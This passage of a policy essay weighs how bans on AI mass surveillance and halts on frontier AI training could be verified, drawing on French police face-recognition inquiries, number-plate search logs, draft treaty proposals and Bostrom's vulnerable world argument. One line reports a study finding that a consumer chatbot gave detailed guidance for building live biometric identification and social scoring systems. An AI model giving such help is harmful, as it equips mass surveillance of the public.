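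The experiments also measured only a single exposure, well before company leaders' warnings filled the news in September 2026. Among immediate harms, participants worried most about bias, misinformation and job losses, so the results provide little evidence on whether extinction headlines reduce concern about surveillance in particular.

Other research suggests that catastrophic-risk campaigners have more to gain from cooperation than rights groups do. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction haven't produced lasting public mobilisation. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and don't see how the danger relates to their own lives. Concern rises when campaigners talk about nearer harms, such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health. Surveillance might have the same effect, but it isn't among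 their examples. Campaigners who follow this advice might also choose to talk about jobs and leave surveillance to other groups.

### How to tell whether a joint campaign is working

The two movements could test the public's reaction before campaigning together. Researchers would randomly assign people to a message about live face matching, a message about extinction, both messages or neither. They would then ask everyone to sign a petition for a ban on live matching, and to divide ten hours of parliamentary time between several issues, so that people have to choose between issues in a way that rating scales don't require. If fewer people signed after both messages than after the surveillance message alone, privacy groups would lose support by joining forces. To have a good chance of detecting a fall in the share who sign from 50% to 45%, the researchers would need about 1,600 people in each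 group, or 6,400 in all, which is fewer than Hoes and Gilardi recruited.

Researchers could use public records to count lawmakers' hearings, questions and draft clauses on biometric surveillance before and after the campaigns join forces, and compare the counts with those from a country where the campaigns stay apart. They could also track foundations' grants. If funders that support both causes cut their surveillance grants while spending more on frontier AI, that would support the 2023 objection. New donors to the joint campaign and steady surveillance funding would count against it.

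Negotiators could test the argument that a shorter list would win more signatories by circulating a draft with the surveillance clause in brackets, the usual way to mark disputed text. Including the clause would lose the states that would sign only without it. But some states might sign only because of the clause, so counting just the losses would make the joint list look worse than it is. States that would refuse both versions would not count as losses.

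Signatures on open letters are weaker evidence, because signing takes so little effort. The Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which campaigns for rights-based AI rules, have both endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*. It would be stronger evidence if the Future of Life Institute spent money and staff time on a ban on live face matching, or if Amnesty called for a limit on frontier AI because of the danger of losing control of it.

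The most useful warning sign for privacy groups would be a surveillance clause that disappears between the first draft and the final text while the rest remains. They could guard against this by agreeing in advance to withdraw their support if it happens and continuing to campaign for a separate ban in the meantime.

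## Can limits be checked, and would limits on advanced AI require surveillance?

A treaty clause on surveillance needs someone to check that governments obey it. In CIVICUS's *Setting clear red lines for AI is not about stifling innovation*, Gabriel Wang of AI4NGO, a group that helps civil society organisations use AI, says any treaty on red lines should include auditable verification and an independent oversight body. These would cover both forbidden uses, such as mass surveillance, and forbidden behaviours, such as unauthorised self-improvement. But face matching needs so little equipment that it is hard to detect. A halt on frontier AI looks easier to verify because a frontier training run fills a large building, although some of the proposed checks would themselves be a form of surveillance.

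### What an inspector could see

Suppose the imagined city's government has signed a ban on live face matching, and an inspector arrives. She can count the 5,000 cameras from the street, but a camera looks the same whether its software counts cars or recognises faces.

An inspector can learn more from procurement records and export licences, provided that the city bought its software and the seller described it accurately. These records don't cover a system that the city's own engineers built from free code. Building one has become easier. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) found that a consumer chatbot can give detailed technical guidance for building live biometric identification and social scoring systems. If every lawful search needs a court order, the inspector can also compare the number of orders with the number of searches in the system's logs.

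France shows how such records can mislead. In November 2023 the investigative outlet Disclose reported that French police had secretly been using face recognition software from the Israeli company BriefCam for eight years. The interior ministry had its own inspectorates investigate. Their report, *Usage de logiciels d'analyse vidéo par les services de la police* (Duthe, Girault and colleagues, 2024), found that the police had bought BriefCam in 2015 to search recordings in criminal investigations, and that the gendarmerie, France's other national police force, had followed in 2017. The product had no face recognition at the time. BriefCam added it from November 2018, and every licence the forces bought or renewed after that included it. Anyone who had checked the original contracts would have found no face recognition and would have had no reason to check again.

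The French inspectors couldn't tell from the software how often officers had used the feature. The system erased its connection logs after 365 days, and the logs had never shown which functions a user switched on. The inspectors had to ask the police units, and said they were sure of the units' good faith. The units reported a single use of face recognition in a criminal case, which was illegal and implicated nobody. That may well be true, but a unit that had broken the law more often would have had an obvious reason not to report it. The inspectors' mandate also excluded the intelligence services.

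In a separate inquiry, France's data protection authority, CNIL, sent the ministry a questionnaire on 6 December 2023, received an answer on 18 March 2024 and then inspected on site. In a December 2024 notice, it reported finding no real-time use by the two national forces (CNIL, 2024). The gendarmerie had suspended BriefCam three days after the press report and later uninstalled it, according to a ministry reply published by the Assemblée nationale. Uninstalling software stops misuse, but it can leave an inspector with less to examine.

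Technical inspection of a camera network is possible, and court action can lead to it. In November 2023, a court in Caen ordered a group of municipalities in Normandy to delete the data they had collected with BriefCam. The municipalities brought in an outside firm to examine the system, according to CNPP's *Rapport d'expertise technique*. But in both French cases, the inspection came after years of use, and the national inquiries began only because of a press report.

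### A change of settings

Suppose the ban lets the city search its recordings for one murder suspect but not scan crowds live. An operator could break the ban just by connecting the permitted search program to the existing live cameras and loading a longer watchlist, then restore the old settings before the inspector's next visit. Suppliers can also change what a system does. *Annexe 4 International Briefcam* (2025), which covers police software in other countries, describes a product called Investigator whose maker can develop and add new "detectors".

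The inspector would not notice the extra computing either. Checking 100,000 faces a day against a watchlist of 10,000 takes a billion comparisons. At about 1,000 arithmetic operations each, that is a trillion operations, which an ordinary laptop can do in seconds.

Arms control has the same problem. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) argues that when permitted and forbidden uses of a technology look alike, states need better intelligence or more intrusive inspections. War on the Rocks uses their comparison of missile silos, which are large and stay in one place, with a fermenter that might be making beer, vaccines or biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no standing inspection system, partly for this reason and partly because of political disputes. Face matching is much more like the fermenter, because its permitted and forbidden uses are hard to tell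 apart.

A treaty could make inspection easier by forbidding the capability instead of the use. If no public camera network may have face-matching software installed, inspectors can prove a breach by finding the software, without establishing who ran it and when. BriefCam would have breached such a rule from the first licence that included face recognition. However, police would also lose the permitted searches or have to run them on separate machines.

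That approach wouldn't help with a limit that depends on scale. Participants at a July 2026 meeting in Geneva said that cumulative effects can make a use of AI inherently objectionable, and gave mass surveillance as an example, according to Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026). An inspector can't see a cumulative effect at one site and would need the records of every agency that shares the data.

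### Logs, leaks and secrecy

Access logs are probably the best evidence of how officials use a surveillance system, if outsiders can read them. Researchers in the United States used a public records request to obtain search logs for Flock's number plate network from a police department in Illinois. 404 Media's *ICE Taps into Nationwide AI-Enabled Camera Network, Data Shows* revealed that local police had run searches for the federal immigration agency, which had no formal contract with Flock. Reason counts more than 4,000 immigration-related searches in eleven months. Illinois law forbids using the data for such searches.

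Other groups have examined the same kind of record. *Leaving the Door Wide Open* (2025), from the University of Washington Center for Human Rights (UWCHR), identified at least ten police departments in Washington state whose networks the US Border Patrol had apparently searched without their explicit permission. The digital rights group EFF found that more than 80 agencies had used stereotypes about Romani people in their searches, often without mentioning a suspected crime.

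These discoveries depended on officers typing in honest reasons. The ACLU, an American civil liberties organisation, argues that logs based on self-reporting aren't an adequate check, and an officer who types only "investigation" reveals little. The supplier also decides what the logs contain. The activist site Have I Been Flocked's *Flock Decides Cops Can't Be Trusted with Cop Data* quotes a police reply that a December 2025 update removed officers' names and number plates from the network audit logs. Even so, Institute for Justice's *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026) lists more than 100 incidents involving plate readers, including cases of romantic stalking.

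Secrecy laws hide much of this evidence when intelligence agencies run the surveillance, which is where it matters most. Governments usually exempt these agencies from records requests, and in Britain a telecoms company that reveals an interception warrant without permission commits a crime. The AI Act's national security exemption also prevents EU regulators from inspecting such surveillance. A government could therefore let inspectors into its police control rooms but move the face matching to an intelligence agency. Most of what the public knows about such agencies comes from leaks, such as Edward Snowden's.

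Governments also have little reason to inspect each other. Arms control works partly because each side fears the other's weapons, but France is in no danger if Hungary scans faces at a march in Budapest. Still, the Optional Protocol to the UN Convention against Torture is a precedent for international inspection of how governments treat their own people. It allows an international committee to visit prisons and police cells, and requires each party to set up its own inspection body. A similar arrangement for camera networks would be worth trying, but the governments with the worst records could refuse to join.

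A ban on AI mass surveillance can be checked, though imperfectly, in countries with open records, independent courts and a free press. In a dictatorship, inspectors could confirm that the cameras exist, but little else.

### Why training runs are easier to find

Training a frontier model leaves far more physical evidence. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) defines large-scale AI work as the use of thousands of high-end chips for several months. Only a few companies can make those chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that the data centres that house them use a lot of electricity and give off heat that infrared imaging can detect. EU law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, which is ten trillion times as many as the city's daily face comparisons.

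Finding a data centre doesn't reveal what it is being used for. A power meter can't distinguish AI training from a climate simulation. Software that also measures network traffic and memory use has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy in cooperative conditions, but Ansari notes that nobody has systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work.

Research is also much harder to detect than training. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that around half of the innovations behind two leading models required the equivalent of fewer than eight Nvidia H100s, which are widely used data centre chips. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. Such research matters because it makes later training cheaper.

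### What checking a halt would involve

The most detailed plan for a halt is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley research organisation that considers superintelligence likely to cause extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to enforce the treaty. The treaty would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. Research that leads towards superintelligence would also be forbidden.

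Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, from features inside chips to interviews with staff, each of which could in principle verify compliance on its own. Ansari rates 20 hardware mechanisms and finds that those a treaty needs most are the least mature. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), whistleblower programmes and interviews are feasible within a year. The table shows whose information each of the main methods would collect.

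| Method | Information collected | Whom it reaches | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Location and owner of each AI chip | Companies and other owners of AI chips | New chips are traceable through a few makers; finding existing ones takes police and intelligence work |
| Data centre inspection | Equipment, power use, training code | Companies, and staff on site | Coarse power monitoring works now |
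| Cloud customer checks | Customers' identity, ownership and chip use | Companies and their large customers | Billing data exist now; identity checks are close |
| On-chip meters and network taps | Amount of computing; in some designs, code and data | Companies, and users if content is readable | Meters need 18 months to 4 years of development, then 4 years to spread |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | What staff know | Staff | Within a year |
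| Workplace monitoring | Activity on work devices, entry records | Staff | Common in companies; outside inspectors would be new |
| Intelligence gathering | Communications, finances, informants' reports | Companies, staff, people close to them and possibly the public | In use for other purposes |
| Monitoring of AI use | Prompts, tool use and answers | Everyone who uses the models | Companies scan already; proving full coverage is hard |

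Most of these methods apply to companies, and careful design can limit what inspectors learn. For example, software could scan a company's training code and report only whether the code breaks the rules. Baker and colleagues confine their proposals to large-scale computing partly to avoid intruding on smaller users.

Staff would have much less privacy. Scher lists 28 methods, among them monitoring software on researchers' work devices, secured offices without personal phones, sting operations and polygraphs. He admits that scientists haven't shown polygraphs to be reliable for screening. He estimates that tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. That is a small group compared with a city's population, but they might reasonably object to being under suspicion because of their profession.

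Monitoring AI use would extend to the public, because classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) would scan every prompt and answer for signs that anyone was using a model for forbidden research. AI companies already scan for some prohibited uses, but a treaty would make this a legal duty and require companies to prove to outsiders that they had missed nothing. The system would have the same weakness as the city's cameras, because a government could change the classifier's instructions to flag people planning a demonstration.

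Scher and colleagues hoped to avoid this. They argued that if governments stopped AI development early enough, inspectors would need to control only training. Once a model can cause a catastrophe or automate much of AI research, inspectors would also have to control how people use it, which is more invasive. AI companies are increasingly automating their research, so the less invasive option may not be available for long. People who care about privacy therefore have a reason to want any halt to come early.

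### From data centres to home computers

The monitoring could extend even further over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls to a third each year. To keep the same control over what people can build, inspectors would have to reduce the minimum size of the clusters they monitor to a third each year too.

After one year of such progress, about five chips would do the work of the 16 H100s in their limit, and after two years fewer than two would. After four years, the same work would take a fifth of one chip, which is roughly the power of a top gaming graphics card in 2025. The training limits would weaken in the same way. A model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take just over 10²² after four years, so a run barely large enough to need approval could produce a model the treaty was meant to forbid.

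The draft would restrict research so that the computing needed for training stops falling. Scher and colleagues would rather monitor thousands of specialists than everybody's computer. They doubt that monitoring home computers is possible and say it would be morally undesirable. But the restriction might fail, because progress can come in jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven. A few secret or careless discoveries could make training possible on home computers, which the research ban was meant to prevent.

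They also respond to the charge that their treaty would enable authoritarian rule. They accept that governments could abuse it, but think the present course is worse because it might leave one to ten people in control of a superintelligence. That comparison is fair if superintelligence is close and someone can control it. They are less convincing when they say the US government already conducts extensive surveillance, including of Americans, because privacy groups regard that surveillance as part of the problem.

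### The vulnerable world argument

Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) is the best-known philosophical argument about whether a technology could ever justify watching everyone. It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but the urn may also contain a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

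Bostrom's main example is an imaginary history in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Trying to ban the materials or keep the method secret would be hopeless. Deterrence would fail because a few people would use the bomb whatever the consequences for themselves. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would do so, or over 8,000 people worldwide. States could protect themselves only by watching everyone closely enough to stop an attack during its preparation.

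Bostrom describes a possible system in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, AI interprets the recordings as they arrive, and officers review anything suspicious. He estimates that monitoring the whole world would cost less than 1% of global output if the cost fell to about $140 a year per person. He adds that such a system would take years to build, while a dangerous discovery might give only days or hours of warning. A government that waited for proof before building it could therefore be too late.

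He calls it an open question whether the urn contains a black ball, and doesn't judge whether the surveillance would be worthwhile overall. He warns that it could protect despots from rebellion and leave people with unpopular beliefs nowhere to hide. Even a system kept on standby would be "turnkey totalitarianism", he says, and to reduce that danger he suggests requiring several independent bodies to consent before it can operate. In practice he would start with narrower steps, such as closer oversight of biology laboratories. He told Cherwell, Oxford's student newspaper, that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance".

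Ćirković's *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* is one published reply. He argues that researchers should map possible technologies in advance to find the dangerous ones, so that governments can avoid developing them. He also thinks that totalitarian rule drives some people to want destruction, so heavy surveillance could create more of the people it is supposed to stop. His main illustration is a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, which isn't evidence of how often this happens. Bostrom's paper contains a partial answer. He estimates that halving the number of people willing to destroy civilisation would reduce this kind of risk by only 5% or 10%, because a sufficiently powerful technology needs so few of them. By the same reasoning, a modest increase in their number wouldn't matter much either.

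*On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that few people want a global catastrophe and that continued technological development isn't inevitable. The second point is more relevant to frontier AI, since a halt is an attempt to stop one part of that development.

Bostrom separates dangers that any individual can cause from dangers that arise when a few powerful actors compete, and he puts a race to build superintelligence in the second group. Solving that problem takes agreements between states, not surveillance of citizens, which might make it worse. His case for mass surveillance would therefore apply to AI only if training became so cheap that individuals could build a catastrophic system at home.

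### Fifty data centres or every computer

An example with invented numbers illustrates the legal difference. A country that halts large training runs has 50 data centres that could hold one, with 200 staff each, and 40 million personal computers. The government can inspect the data centres or install a scanner on every computer. Either measure must pass the article 17 tests of legality, legitimate aim, necessity and proportionality.

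Parliament could authorise both data centre inspections and the scanning of computers, and both would have the legitimate aim of preventing a catastrophe. A law on data centres can name the sites and say what inspectors may examine, but a law on scanning would have to define forbidden AI work precisely enough for a program to recognise it on a student's laptop.

The scan is unnecessary as long as dangerous training takes thousands of chips, because it would find nothing that the inspections miss. The inspections are necessary if companies' own reports are not reliable enough, which is likely when rival countries distrust each other.

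Inspections would affect about 10,000 staff, mostly at work. Inspectors would see commercial secrets, but the Covenant protects individuals, not companies, and inspectors wouldn't need to read customers' messages. The scanner, by contrast, would go through the letters, photographs and medical records of nearly everyone. Suppose 20 people are secretly doing forbidden work, and the scanner detects 90% of them and wrongly flags one in every 10,000 other computers. The police would get 18 correct alerts and about 4,000 wrong ones, and each alert would give them a reason to search somebody's private files.

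If training gets cheap enough to do at home, the scan might be the only way to find a dangerous project, and preventing extinction would be a very strong reason to use it. The government would still have to show that narrower measures, such as controlling the sale of powerful chips, could not work. It would also have to explain how any privacy would remain, given that OHCHR already rejects the indiscriminate retention of communications data. The Covenant lets states suspend article 17 in an emergency that threatens the life of the nation, but only as far as the situation strictly requires. A halt lasting decades, which Scher and colleagues think might be necessary, would be very hard to justify under that exception.

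### Safeguards both camps could accept

Better logs would help with both kinds of limit. They should show which functions someone used, be kept much longer than the 365 days in France, and be held by a body that neither the operator nor the supplier controls. Ansari argues that hardware for checking AI agreements needs to reveal tampering but doesn't have to make it impossible. The same standard would suit a police camera network.

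Whistleblower protection is another good candidate, because it collects no data on people who have done nothing wrong. Scher suggests anonymous channels, rewards and asylum for informants and their families. Privacy groups could ask for the same protection for officials who report illegal surveillance, including those in intelligence agencies, though governments would probably resist this.

Scher suggests that searches of offices and computers require approval from an international judge accepted by the host country. The treaty could also forbid inspectors from passing what they find to police or immigration authorities for other purposes. The Flock searches happened despite an existing Illinois law, so such a rule needs technical barriers as well as a legal ban.

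The hardest safeguard to agree on is a minimum size for the computer systems inspectors may monitor. Privacy groups would want the treaty to exempt personal computers permanently. Catastrophic-risk campaigners would worry that falling costs could make the exemption dangerous, and Scher and colleagues want the coalition to be able to change its thresholds. One compromise would let inspectors tighten the rules for data centres on their own, but require a new treaty, with a vote in each national parliament, before any monitoring of home computers.
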